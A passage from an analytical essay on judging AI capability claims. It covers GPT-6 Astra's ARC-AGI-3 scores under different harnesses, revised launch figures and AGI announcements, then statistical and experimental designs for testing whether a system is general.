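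ARC Prize originally objected to harnesses because they could contain strategies for the games. That objection applies only weakly here, because the adapter consists of general settings that OpenAI also uses in its products. OpenAI says these settings don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3. *ARC-AGI-3* also predicted that the best general ideas from harness research would end up inside the models companies sell.

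The Standard harness, by contrast, has the advantage of testing every model under the same conditions. Live Science describes the adapter as inaccessible to rival developers, while The Next Web says any developer can call the features it uses. Both descriptions make sense because the features are public but belong to OpenAI's system. Researchers also can't read the reasoning the adapter preserves, so they can't check exactly what the model carries from one move to the next.

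Whether that memory belongs to the system depends partly on the definition. Burnell and colleagues would test the product with its built-in tools, while Hendrycks and colleagues might see the adapter as compensating for a memory the model lacks. The 99.9% score is the better evidence of whether the product can learn these games as efficiently as people, but 62.7% is the right figure for comparing Astra with other models' official scores.

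OpenAI's launch table listed Astra's 99.9%, obtained with the adapter, beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, both obtained with the standard software. A footnote disclosed Astra's harness, but many readers never saw it. The Next Web admits that its launch coverage repeated the comparison with Sol without mentioning the harness.

Under the same harness, Astra still leads Sol by 62.7% to 7.8%. Even with OpenAI's preferred settings, Sol reached only 38.3%, and that was on the easier public games. The improvement over Sol is therefore real and large. The lead over Opus 5 is harder to judge. According to The Next Web, Nvidia built a harness with which Opus 5 cleared every level, but that doesn't show how many moves it needed.

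### Figures that changed after the launch

Some of Astra's other results changed after they were published. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, written for *Fortune*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the launch page.

| Result | First version | Later on September 3 | By September 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
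| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, recent version of ExploitBench | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review |

An embargoed draft also gave Astra a score of 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, a figure that later became 99.9%. ARC Prize's table suggests an innocent explanation for the change, since it lists 98.6% as the adapter score at maximum effort and 99.9% as the score at high effort.

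Some of the changes worked against Astra. Doubling Sol's score on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, made Astra's improvement look smaller. On a test of medical answers, the changes raised Fable 5.1's score from 56.6% to 58.1% and Opus 5's from 54.5% to 56.4%. OpenAI told *Fortune* that most evaluations vary by a few points and that it had made fixes to give its best estimates. It later restored the original figures for Fable 5.1 in mathematics and Sol on ExploitBench.

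A few problems can also shift the mathematics scores by several percentage points. The scores are all consistent with a test of 41 scored problems, each worth about 2.4 points. If the test had 41 problems, the fall from 87.8% to 78% is a difference of four problems.

Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two AI researchers at Stanford, raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning tests under different conditions to get the highest score. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, was less suspicious, saying that the model version, its settings and the grading often still change in the last days before a launch. Brief score changes in both directions fit his explanation at least as well as theirs. But Reuel and Hardy also found that OpenAI's technical document did not even give the number of questions in its hallucination test, and without such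 details nobody outside the company can tell which explanation is right. Chen wants companies to explain what changed whenever they revise a score.

Tests with the same label can give even more different results. OpenAI reported that Astra hallucinated 4.2% of the time on its internal benchmark. On a knowledge test run by Artificial Analysis, the figure was 51%. Both tests found an improvement over Sol, which had 12.2% and 92% respectively, but they would give a customer very different answers about how often Astra makes things up.

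A reader's impression of Astra also depends on which results come first. OpenAI's opening paragraph named three tests on which the model scored between 98% and 100%. OpenAI's tables further down also reported the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. Astra scored 61.2 on the index, barely above Sol's 60.9 and below Fable 5.1's 65.7. Someone who read only the first paragraph would have expected a much bigger gap between Astra and Sol.

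### What people concluded from the result

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced on social media that ARC-AGI-3 was saturated. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that he told journalists it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* quotes a shorter version without the hedge, "welcome to the AGI era". Besides the benchmark result, Brockman stressed how quickly Astra could use a computer. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, went further and wrote that AGI had arrived. Nvidia makes AI chips and is a major partner of OpenAI, so both men had a commercial interest in the claim.

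ARC Prize was more cautious, though it had more reason than most to stress the importance of its own test. Its president, Greg Kamradt, said that Astra had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark and represented real progress toward generalization. But he did not call it AGI, and he noted that ARC Prize, when it released the games, had ruled out inferring AGI from success on them. Mike Knoop, a co-founder, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

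Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that the games measure only one part of intelligence. He was also very confident that someone would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He gave no example, so this is a prediction, but people can test it.

Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected to the claim itself. To judge whether Astra is "generally smarter than humans", one of OpenAI's descriptions of AGI, she would need to know which humans, at what tasks, and with what tools and memory. The dispute over the two harnesses shows why tools and memory matter. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI a poorly defined and "irrelevant marketing term", which is in tension with the announcement by the company's president.

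ARC Prize's reading fits the evidence best. A near-perfect score on unfamiliar games is strong evidence that the whole system can learn new rules of this kind quickly. It is better evidence of general capability than another high score on exam questions, because the model could not have looked up the rules of private games. But it doesn't show that the system would learn as efficiently when working for months, dealing with people or acting in a world whose rules change.

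### Replacing each solved version with a harder one

ARC Prize responds to success by making a new test. The original ARC-AGI appeared in 2019, and the winning program in the first competition solved about 20% of its private puzzles in 2020. The best competition entry reached 53.5% in 2024, and Astra now scores 98.5%. A harder version followed in March 2025, and Astra scores 95.0% on it. A model came close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 less than six months after its release.

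One reason to replace a version is subtle contamination. The puzzles store each color as a number. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt did not mention ARC-AGI or say which color each number stood for, but the model's reasoning used the right colors. ARC Prize took this as strong evidence that the training data contained plenty of ARC material. A developer could also have a model write and solve millions of similar puzzles, then train on the solutions, which would make the private puzzles familiar even if they stayed secret.

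For this reason, ARC Prize made the private games in the third version different from the public ones. This makes training on imitations less useful but can't rule it out. OpenAI's assurance about Astra covers the harness settings, not whether the model was trained on similar games.

The other reason is that ARC Prize wants the series to measure the "residual gap" between AI and people, who can learn any skill efficiently. It describes this gap as a moving target by definition. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), its report on the 2025 competition, describes every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI".

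This aim also creates a selection effect, but in the opposite direction from a developer's launch table. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of task that people find easy, and a model fails at 10 of them. It would score 0% on a test built only from those 10, although it can do 99% of all 1,000. The 0.50% that Opus 4.6 scored in March was good evidence of a serious weakness, but it did not show how common such weaknesses were.

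The practice does produce testable claims. *ARC-AGI-3* stated in advance that beating the benchmark meant matching human efficiency on private games the system had never seen. With its adapter, Astra essentially did so on the semi-private set, and ARC Prize acknowledged the result.

Successive versions also suggest that test makers now need longer tasks to find something easy for people and hard for AI. People needed about 30 seconds for a typical puzzle in the first version and about 300 seconds in the second. In the third, a successful attempt at a whole game took a median of 8.1 minutes. The formats differ, so these times are only roughly comparable. If the next version takes more effort to build and stays hard for AI for an even shorter time, that will be evidence that the gap between people and AI is closing.

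The wider claim about AGI is harder to test this way, because Chollet's criterion doesn't limit how long the search for another test can go on. ARC Prize tried 414 candidate games on people to produce the current set, but it hasn't said how many candidates would have to fail to show a gap before it accepted that none remains.

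## Test designs that can separate general from narrow capability

A benchmark built from tasks that are hard for AI systems, like ARC Prize's, can't show how common such weaknesses are. To test a claim that a system is general, testers have to decide which tasks the claim covers, choose some of them at random, and add checks that a system with only narrow skills would probably fail.

### What makes a test severe

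The philosopher Deborah Mayo sets out the reasoning behind such checks in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2018). Her minimal rule is that nobody has evidence for a claim if they have done nothing to rule out the ways it may be false. She calls a favorable result "bad evidence, no test" if the method would almost certainly have produced it even if the claim were false.

One of her examples comes from Duke University, where over 100 patients signed up between 2007 and 2010 for trials in which a computer model chose their cancer treatment, supposedly by predicting how each would respond to chemotherapy. A student warned that the developers had dropped more than half of the original samples and kept only those that fit the model best. When researchers at another cancer center kept the training and test samples properly apart, the predictions were no better than chance. Held-out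 data therefore help only if testers also keep unfavorable results.

In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) requires that the data agree with the claim and that the claim would have been very unlikely to pass so well if it were false. A high score meets the first requirement. Whether it meets the second depends on the test and on how someone chose the result.

Suppose a narrow system has a 10% chance of passing a test. A pass is then fairly severe evidence against the hypothesis that the system is narrow, because such a system would fail 90% of the time. Now suppose the developer tries ten independent tests like this and announces one pass. A narrow system would pass at least one of them 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰), so the announcement is weak evidence. The likelihood ratio for the announced test is the same in both cases, which is one of Mayo's objections to relying on such ratios. Their defenders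 can answer that the calculation should include all ten results, but this is possible only if the developer discloses the other nine.

Her other objection is to the choice of rival hypothesis. A single white swan refutes the hypothesis that all swans are black, but it hardly supports the hypothesis that 90% are white, because it is also consistent with 30% or 60% being white. Likewise, ruling out memorization does not rule out subtler shortcuts.

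### The design, step by step

Suppose a developer claims that its system can learn and apply new written rules as well as an educated adult. Testers could proceed as follows:

1. State the claim and its rivals. Perhaps the system only recalls the most similar real rules it saw in training, or picks whichever rule shares the most words with the question.
2. Write down what the claim and each rival predict for each kind of item.
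3. Declare the range of tasks. The testers might list 400 families, such as rules for board games, parcel rates, library fines and invented grammars.
4. Draw whole families from the list at random and keep them from the developer.
5. Alter features that shouldn't matter, such as people's names or the order of the rules.
6. Add controls that a narrow system would fail.
7. Give people the same items, with the same instructions, time and tools.
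8. Report the results item by item and family by family.

The predictions in the second step show which items are worth writing:

| Kind of item | Learns new rules | Recalls similar real rules | Matches words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented rules close to real ones | Passes | Passes | Often passes |
| Invented rules that contradict real ones | Passes | Fails | Often passes |
| Familiar rules, question in different words | Passes | Passes | Fails |
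| Invented rules that contradict real ones, question in different words | Passes | Fails | Fails |

Items of the first kind can't separate the explanations. Items of the last kind are the most useful, because a system that recalls rules in some cases and matches words in others could pass the first three kinds but would fail these. Testers can also check the table by running a simple word-matching program on the items. If the program gets 60% right, the control is weaker than they thought.

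The held-out material has to match the developer's claim. Reynolds recommends holding out complete templates for a claim about new kinds of question, a different system for a claim about other systems, and a later period for a claim about the future. If the developer has practiced on parcel rates, a correct answer to a new question about parcel rates shows only that the system can answer more questions of that kind. Asking one system the same question 20 times gives a better estimate of its performance on that question, but the repeats still count as one question.

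### How much 20 families can show

If the testers draw 20 families at random, write 50 items for each, and the system answers all 1,000 correctly, it could still fail some of the families they didn't draw.

Let p be the share of all the families on the list that the system would pass. The chance that it passes 20 randomly drawn families is about p²⁰. The testers then look for the value of p at which a perfect result would happen only 5% of the time:

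p²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.861

They can say with 95% confidence that the system would pass at least 86% of the families, so it might still fail up to about one in seven.

Treating the 1,000 items as independent gives a much higher figure, 0.05^(1/1000), or about 99.7%, but it ignores the fact that a system tends to pass or fail the items in a family together. This is like surveying 50 residents in each of 20 villages and claiming to have sampled 1,000 villages. A system that has understood one parcel-rate question will probably manage the next, so the 50 parcel-rate items are a good test of whether it can handle parcel rates but reveal almost nothing about whether it can handle invented grammars.

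If the families made no difference, 99.7% would be a correct lower bound on the share of items the system can answer. But after a perfect score, testers have no failures to check for clustering, so the lower figure is safer.

| Result | Lower bound on the share of families passed (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 19 of 20 | 78% |
| 20 of 20 | 86% |
| 59 of 59 | 95% |
| 299 of 299 | 99% |

The last two rows assume a list much longer than 400 families. On a short list, testing most of the families leaves fewer untested ones that could give unexpected results.

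By the same arithmetic, a system that could pass only half of the families would have less than one chance in a million of passing all 20, so a perfect result practically rules out such a system. A system that could pass 90% of them would still get a perfect result 12% of the time.

The calculation is valid only for a random draw, so the 86% has no basis if the testers choose the 20 families that are easiest to write or the developer suggests them. The figure also doesn't apply to families missing from the list, and it gives library fines the same weight as tax law.

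### Which variation a score averages over

Scores also vary with the wording of the questions, the grader and luck. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and other educational psychologists set out in 1972, separates these sources of variation so that testers can see which ones a score averages over.

The usual example in generalizability theory is a writing exam. In NCME's *Introduction to Generalizability Theory* (2025), slides from a professional body for educational testing, 100 people write on four prompts and two raters mark every essay. The prompts and raters represent all those the examiners would have accepted, which the theory calls the universe of admissible observations. Brennan's *Generalizability Theory* divides the variation in such scores into seven parts. Three come from the people, the prompts and the raters, and three from the interactions between each pair. The seventh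 combines the three-way interaction with every other source of error.

The interactions between students and prompts matter most here. If one student writes well about sports and badly about history, and another does the reverse, their ranking depends on the prompt. Adding a hundred raters would only measure performance on that prompt more precisely, so the examiners need more prompts to measure general writing ability.

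In a test of AI, the system takes the place of the student. If the test has several families with several items in each, and every system gets the same items, a simple version of the theory gives:

error variance = B / F + C / (F × N)

generalizability = A / (A + error variance)

- A is the variance between systems in their average over all families, which is what the testers want to measure.
- B is the variance from systems doing better in some families than in others, relative to their rivals.
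- C is the remaining variance, from individual items and chance.
- F is the number of families, and N is the number of items in each.

A generalizability of 1 would mean that differences between the scores reflect only real differences between the systems over the whole range. Take A = 25, B = 100 and C = 1,600, and spend 1,000 items in three ways:

| Families | Items in each | Error variance | Generalizability |
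|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 101.6 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 50 | 6.6 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.6 | 0.91 |

With one family, even infinitely many items would leave the figure at 25 / 125, or 0.20, because N does not appear under B.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, used 350,000 grades to measure a ceiling of this kind in benchmarks where an AI model grades the answers. Testers usually use only one grader. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, no number of questions could raise the generalizability of a single grader's scores above 0.60 when the pool of graders included a deliberately weak one. With only the six current models as graders, the ceiling was 0.798, just under the usual standard of 0.8, and reaching the standard took five graders.

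Changing the procedure worked better than adding graders. When graders chose the better of two answers instead of marking each one, the ceiling rose to 0.986. But the order of the answers now affected the results, and a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second. Testers can correct for this by showing every pair in both orders.

Repeating a test can also mislead. In Anand's first attempt, 99.8% of the repeated gradings were exact copies because the service that ran the models had stored the earlier replies, which would have made the graders look perfectly consistent. Few papers let readers check for problems like this. Of the 628 papers Anand counted, at most about a fifth stated whether the evaluation had been run more than once.

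Differences between benchmarks can be larger than differences between graders. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested models on four safety benchmarks with four kinds of software around them. The interaction between model and benchmark made up about 59% of the random variation, so which model looked safest depended heavily on the benchmark. Even a study with 12 benchmarks and eight kinds of software would reach a generalizability of only about 0.51, though this projection is very uncertain because the study had at most six models. The result is compatible with the high correlations between capability benchmarks, which come from comparing a much wider range of old and new models.

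*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends planning a test by running a small pilot study that varies the items, the wording and the number of repeats, then calculating how much error would remain under each larger design. The result depends on which wordings and graders the pilot included, so the paper treats the method as a diagnostic tool rather than a mechanical rule.

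### A clever horse and some helpful puppets

Statistics can show that a success is stable without showing what caused it. Psychologists who study animals and infants have long faced this problem, since their subjects can't explain themselves and observers readily attribute human thoughts to them. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell argues in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a 2025 lecture, that people who test AI should borrow these psychologists' methods.

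Her first case is Clever Hans, a horse in Germany that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. People suspected that his trainer was signaling to him, but he could perform without the trainer, and in 1904 an official study concluded that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tried conditions in which the questioner didn't know the answer or Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans failed in both, because he had been watching for small, involuntary changes in the questioner's expression that showed him when to stop.

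The official study had many correct answers, and more correct answers would not have exposed the error. Pfungst succeeded because he removed the cue that the rival explanation relied on. Someone testing a language model could do the same with the wording of questions, by asking each question in one version that hints at the right answer, one that hints at a wrong answer and one that gives no hint.

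Designing good controls may take several attempts. In a 2007 experiment, infants watched a wooden circle with eyes try to climb a hill. A triangle pushed it up, and a square pushed it down. Almost all the infants then reached for the helpful triangle. After testing some rival explanations, such as a preference for upward movement, the researchers concluded that babies prefer those who help others.

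In 2012, another group noticed that the circle bounced at the top only in the helpful scene. When they moved the bouncing to the other scene, infants preferred the character in that scene instead. When the circle bounced in both scenes, the infants chose evenly. The original study's lead author replied in 2015 that the new scenes had made it harder for infants to see what the circle was trying to do. In 2024, a much larger replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

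Mitchell says that such exchanges are rare in AI, where reviewers tend to dismiss replications as lacking novelty. Speed is another obstacle, because I expect any model would be off the market long before a 17-year argument about it ended.

### The dispute over theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or know. Psychologists often test it in children with false-belief stories. In one, a bag full of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag and can't see inside it, reads the label. A child who says that Sam expects chocolate has separated Sam's belief from the facts.

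In February 2023, *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, by Michal Kosinski of Stanford University, reported that a late-2022 version of GPT-3 solved 93% of such stories, about as many as nine-year-olds do. Within weeks, the Harvard psychologist Tomer Ullman replied with *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. In one of his versions the bag was transparent, so Sam could see the popcorn, but the model still answered that she expected chocolate. A system that had learned only how these stories usually end would make this mistake. Ullman argued that testers should start out skeptical and give such failures more weight than a high average score.

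Kosinski added controls to the version he published in 2024. Each of 40 tasks now had eight scenarios, including some in which the character's belief was true, and a model had to get all eight right. The GPT-3 version that had scored 93% now solved 20% of the tasks. The stricter scoring explains part of the drop, since a model with a 93% chance on each of eight independent scenarios would get all eight right only 56% of the time. The rest of the drop suggests that the new scenarios were harder for the model. GPT-4 solved 75%, about the level of six-year-olds, so the stricter test still showed a large improvement between models.

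James Strachan and colleagues compared models with 1,907 people in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024). GPT-4 matched or beat people at understanding false beliefs, hints and misdirection, but it did badly at recognizing a faux pas, where someone says something hurtful without knowing it. Llama 2 seemed better than people at this. The researchers then varied whether the speaker was likely to have known, and Llama 2's advantage disappeared, because it tended to answer that the speaker didn't know in any case. The same control showed that GPT-4's weakness was mostly a reluctance to commit to an answer.

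These scores come from models of 2022 to 2024, which are now several generations old. Ullman's stories have been on the internet since 2023, so a current model that passes them would not settle the dispute, and testers would need new alterations.

### Changing what should not matter

Besides changing a detail that should change the answer, as Ullman did, testers can change details that should not affect the solver's ability. Mitchell and Martha Lewis did this with letter puzzles on which GPT-3 had done better than people or nearly as well. In a typical puzzle, abc changes to abd, and the solver must make the matching change to pqrs. They gave solvers an alphabet with some letters reordered, or one made of symbols. People did about as well as before, while the GPT models did substantially worse.

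The original researchers objected that the new alphabets also required precise counting, which those models were bad at, and showed that a model able to write and run code could solve the puzzles. If they are right, the altered puzzles tested counting as well as analogy, and a model could fail because of either. The difference matters to someone who wants to know whether the model can reason by analogy, though it may not matter to a user who needs a reliable answer.

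Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, tested a change that added no demands of this kind. They put about 10,000 tokens of nonsense words in front of questions from four benchmarks and tested eight models, including GPT-5.5. They asked each question 20 times with the nonsense and 20 times without it, then compared the success rates.

Reynolds calculates from the study's data that average scores changed by a median of only 0.68 percentage points across the 32 combinations of model and benchmark. But the success rate on a typical question changed by 6.78 points, up for some questions and down for others, so the changes nearly canceled out. The larger figure appears to include chance variation, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. After Zhang and colleagues subtracted the change expected from chance alone, the median was about 4 points.

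On the 10% of GPQA questions with the largest drops, Mistral Large 3's success rate fell by an average of 53 points, compared with 12 for GPT-5.5. The drops occurred on different questions for different models, and the average correlation between models on MMLU-Pro was zero, so a few badly written questions can't explain the effect.

Most of these models answered without reasoning first, although developers get their best scores with reasoning. When GPT-4.1 worked through the MMLU-Pro questions step by step, the loss on its worst tenth fell from 20 points to 6. More reasoning also helped GPT-5.4, although at high effort it still sometimes solved the wrong problem. The study is good evidence that an unchanged average can hide unstable answers, but weaker evidence that the models lack general ability, because it did not have people answer the same questions after reading thousands of nonsense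 words.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons, and the reverse

Altered items show that something has gone wrong, but testers may have to look at how a system reached its answers to find out what. Mitchell's group gave simple ARC-style puzzles to OpenAI's o3 and two other reasoning models, and asked for the rule as well as the finished grid. When they got the grid right, people stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models. The models received the puzzles as text, with a number for each color, and one model based its rule on the size of those numbers, which people looking at colored squares would not see.

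The group found that the rules the models stated nearly always matched the grids they produced, including the wrong ones. This makes it less likely that the stated rules were explanations made up afterwards.

The same models did poorly when they received the puzzles as images. Sometimes, though, they stated the right rule and then failed to apply it, for example because they misjudged the grid's size. The image scores therefore understated the models' grasp of the concepts, while the text scores had overstated it.

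Developmental psychologists often find that a subject may fail a test of an ability it has because the test also demands something else. Jean Piaget observed that infants under about nine months don't search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and concluded that they don't understand it still exists. Many later researchers think infants understand this earlier but forget the toy or can't coordinate the movements to reach it. The remedy is to give the subject an easier way to respond, much as Lawsen proposed letting models write a program for the Tower of Hanoi instead of listing every move.

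The pattern of mistakes is also informative. *Embers of Autoregression*, a study that Mitchell cites, found that GPT-4 made more errors on otherwise equivalent tasks when the right answer was an unusual piece of text. A system that simply carried out the procedure would not show this difference, so the difference suggests that training on ordinary text still influenced the answers.

### Reporting results separately

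A single average does not show any of these patterns. Reynolds describes a hypothetical law firm that wants to use an AI research assistant for two kinds of request. Lawyers check every memo, and the firm will accept serious defects in at most 3% of the checked memos. The firm tests the assistant on 200 requests of each kind, each from a different client's file, then runs every request again with similar but irrelevant cases added to the search results.

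| Request | Defective memos | 95% bound on the true rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clauses | 1 of 200 | At most 2.35% | Supported |
| Termination clauses, irrelevant cases added | 2 of 200 | At most 3.11% | Unresolved |
| Notice periods | 18 of 200 | At least 5.90% | Rejected |

The result in the second row is inconclusive because the true rate may be well below 3%, and the firm needs more cases to find out. If the firm pooled the results for the two kinds of request under ordinary conditions, it would get a defect rate of 4.75%. It would then reject a use that the evidence supports and underestimate the problem with notice periods.

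Testers of general capability should publish each item's family, the wording used, the result of every repeat and the grader's decision. Other researchers can then look for failures that cluster in ways the testers did not expect. If the items must stay secret, testers can publish the results under code numbers.

### Limits of even a well-designed test

Once testers publish a new family of tasks, developers can train on it or on imitations, and fresh items from that family no longer test how a system handles unfamiliar tasks. A secret test also loses some of its value with use, because testing a model through a company's own service usually means sending the company the questions. Testers with a list of 400 families could use 20 at a time and then retire them, but this allows only 20 rounds, and someone has to write all the items.

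When a test is secret, outsiders can't check whether its questions are fair or its answers correct. FrontierMath keeps most of its problems private, and its errors remained in use until Epoch AI corrected them. An independent auditor could inspect a private test, and testers could release each set of items once they retire it, but neither step helps a reader on the day a company announces its score.

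Alterations can also make a task harder for people. Strachan and colleagues found that people failed about half of the items altered in ways like Ullman's, although researchers had assumed that such changes would make no difference to anyone with a theory of mind. A drop in a system's score therefore means little without a human comparison. If people fall from 90% to 80% on the altered items and the system falls from 90% to 50%, harder items may explain 10 points of the system's loss, but the other 30 need another explanation. This subtraction is approximate, particularly when people and the system start from different scores.

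No finite set of tasks can prove unrestricted generality. Newton's theory of gravity passed demanding tests for two centuries, but most of those tests could not have shown that it was wrong, because general relativity predicts almost the same results. As with Goodman's emeralds, an AI system's results will always fit a narrower description too, such as "succeeds at tasks that take less than a day". Testers can rule out that description with longer tasks, but the new results will also fit some other narrower description.

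Evidence can still build up through linked studies of the kind Reynolds describes. A system might pass tests on 59 families of written rules, then on 59 families of rules it must discover itself, and then do as well in jobs that last for weeks. Each result would justify a broader claim than the one before, and anyone who doubted the next claim could name the kind of task they expected the system to fail.

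## Fixing the criterion for AGI in advance

Before anyone runs a test, people who doubt that a system is general should name the tasks they expect it to fail, and people who claim that it is general should say which result would prove them wrong. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has not consistently stated such a criterion. When he claimed in March 2026 that AGI had been achieved (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*), he defined it as the ability to create a $1 billion company, according to Roytburg (2026) in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. Gil Luria, a technology analyst, told Roytburg that such a company remains "a hypothetical" until one person with a model, or an AI agent alone, builds one. Huang announced AGI again in September, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, and did not mention that test. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made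 a similar announcement, and AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) notes that neither man specified a definition, test or threshold in September.

### Why the threshold has to come first

Suppose narrow systems average 60% on a test and general ones 85%, and scores in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points. If testers set the pass mark at 80% in advance, a narrow system passes about 2% of the time and a general one about 69%, so a pass is about 30 times as likely from a general system. If the developer sees the score first and puts the pass mark just below it, every system passes, so a pass is equally likely from either kind.

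The score itself is still evidence, no matter when the pass mark was chosen. In this example, a general system is about 11 times as likely as a narrow one to score 82%. But someone who hears only that the system "passed" learns nothing about it. Readers seldom know how narrow systems would score, so they tend to rely on the threshold.

A developer who waits for the results before defining AGI can also choose the definition that suits them. Astra clearly qualifies as AGI under only one of the six definitions compared earlier, but its developer could announce AGI by citing that one alone.

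### What preregistration requires

To preregister a test, researchers deposit a dated plan before they collect any results, in a place where outsiders can later compare it with what they did. For the claim that a system can learn new written rules as well as an educated adult, the plan might look like this:

| Part of the plan | What the testers write down |
|---|---|
| Definition | The system at least matches the median educated adult at applying rules it has not seen |
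| Tasks | 20 families drawn at random from a published list of 400 |
| Conditions | The model version, harness, reasoning effort, tools and time limit |
| Analysis | One run per item, with every run counted; the system passes a family if it scores at least as high as the median adult |
| Failure | The system passes fewer than 18 families |

A system that could pass 95% of all families would meet this standard about 92% of the time, and one that could pass 60% would meet it about 0.4% of the time. Testers should work out such figures before they start. If a weak system would succeed nearly as often as a strong one, the test isn't worth running.

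Testers may still have to change the plan, for instance if an answer key turns out to be wrong. They can then report the change and give the result with and without it. But preregistering a bad definition, such as calling a system AGI if it beats the world chess champion, doesn't make it a good one.

### A preregistered test of a marketing claim

In a preregistered study that Reynolds cites, Magesh and colleagues tested legal research tools on about 200 legal questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it. By that standard, tools advertised as free of hallucinations hallucinated on more than 17% of the questions.

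One false answer would have refuted the word "free" with or without preregistration, but preregistration matters for the error rate. A tool that is wrong 17% of the time gives about 34 wrong answers to 200 questions. From those results, a hostile critic could publish 30 errors and no correct answers, while the vendor could publish 100 correct answers and no errors. The researchers could not select results in either way because they had committed to a set of questions in advance.

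The study also partly supported the vendors' reliance on legal databases, since their tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without a database. The vendors could have defended a claim of fewer hallucinations. The tools have changed since the study, so the 17% figure may not apply to the versions on sale now. The questions were also not a random sample of what lawyers ask, so a firm's own rate could be higher or lower.

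No test can refute the claim that AGI has arrived unless the speaker defines AGI, whereas the claim that a model is "free of hallucinations" is specific enough for a test to refute.

### The Metaculus question on "weakly general AI"

One of the oldest fixed criteria still in use is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), a question on the forecasting website Metaculus. To count, a single system must do four things, all supposedly easy for a typical college-educated person:

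1. Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot contest.
2. Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to.
3. Reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, using only images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
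4. Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms with less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be "unified", so it should be able to explain its answer to an exam problem or report on its progress in the game. The question can resolve if someone demonstrates such a system, if its developers make a "confident credible statement" that it qualifies, or if the question's author and two experts he chooses decide by majority vote that it does.

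In February 2026, Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, argued that the Atari game was the only criterion left to meet. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that he credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd challenge and GPT-4 with the SAT. However, the question requires a single model to meet all the criteria. A current model could probably repeat all three results, but people could still dispute whether those results satisfy the wording of each criterion.

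GPT-4.5 fooled judges in five-minute conversations. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* describes a harder test in the Loebner finals, where each of four judges questioned one bot and one person for 25 minutes per round, over four rounds. A bot had to fool half the judges to win silver. Metaculus administrators have interpreted the criterion as requiring reasonably well-informed judges who try to expose the machine.

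Even a perfect imitator would sometimes fail. If all four judges could only guess, the chance that at least two would guess wrong is 11/16, or about 69%. "Reliably" passing must therefore mean something other than winning the medal every time. The organizers dropped the judges in 2019 and then ended the contest, so nobody can settle the matter by holding it again under them. *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), a separate Metaculus question about the medal itself, resolved as "Ambiguous". A later Metaculus question on AGI does not depend on the contest because its text defines the Turing test.

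The Winograd criterion has a different weakness, because a system can meet it without showing the understanding its designers had in mind. In a typical item, the system reads that a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because it is too big, and must say what is too big. The challenge was supposed to exclude systems that rely on statistics from large collections of text, but the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* reports that such statistics worked far better than anyone expected.

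The SAT condition is difficult to apply because it limits the training data to ten exams. Developers seldom disclose their training data, and a model trained on much of the internet has very likely seen more than ten. Read literally, the condition could exclude every leading model, however good it is at mathematics.

The requirement for a unified system may also be too weak. A developer could train one language model specifically on SAT problems, Winograd items and *Montezuma's Revenge*. It would be a single network that could describe what it was doing, but the extra training might make it worse at everything else.

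In 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was 3 September 2027, only about six weeks earlier than the October 2025 median. If most forecasters thought only one Atari game remained, they would probably expect an earlier date, so many of them seem to interpret the other criteria more strictly than Mollick does. The address of the Metaculus page still contains "first artificial general intelligence system", which suggests that its author first presented these tasks as a test of AGI and later as a test of a weaker form.

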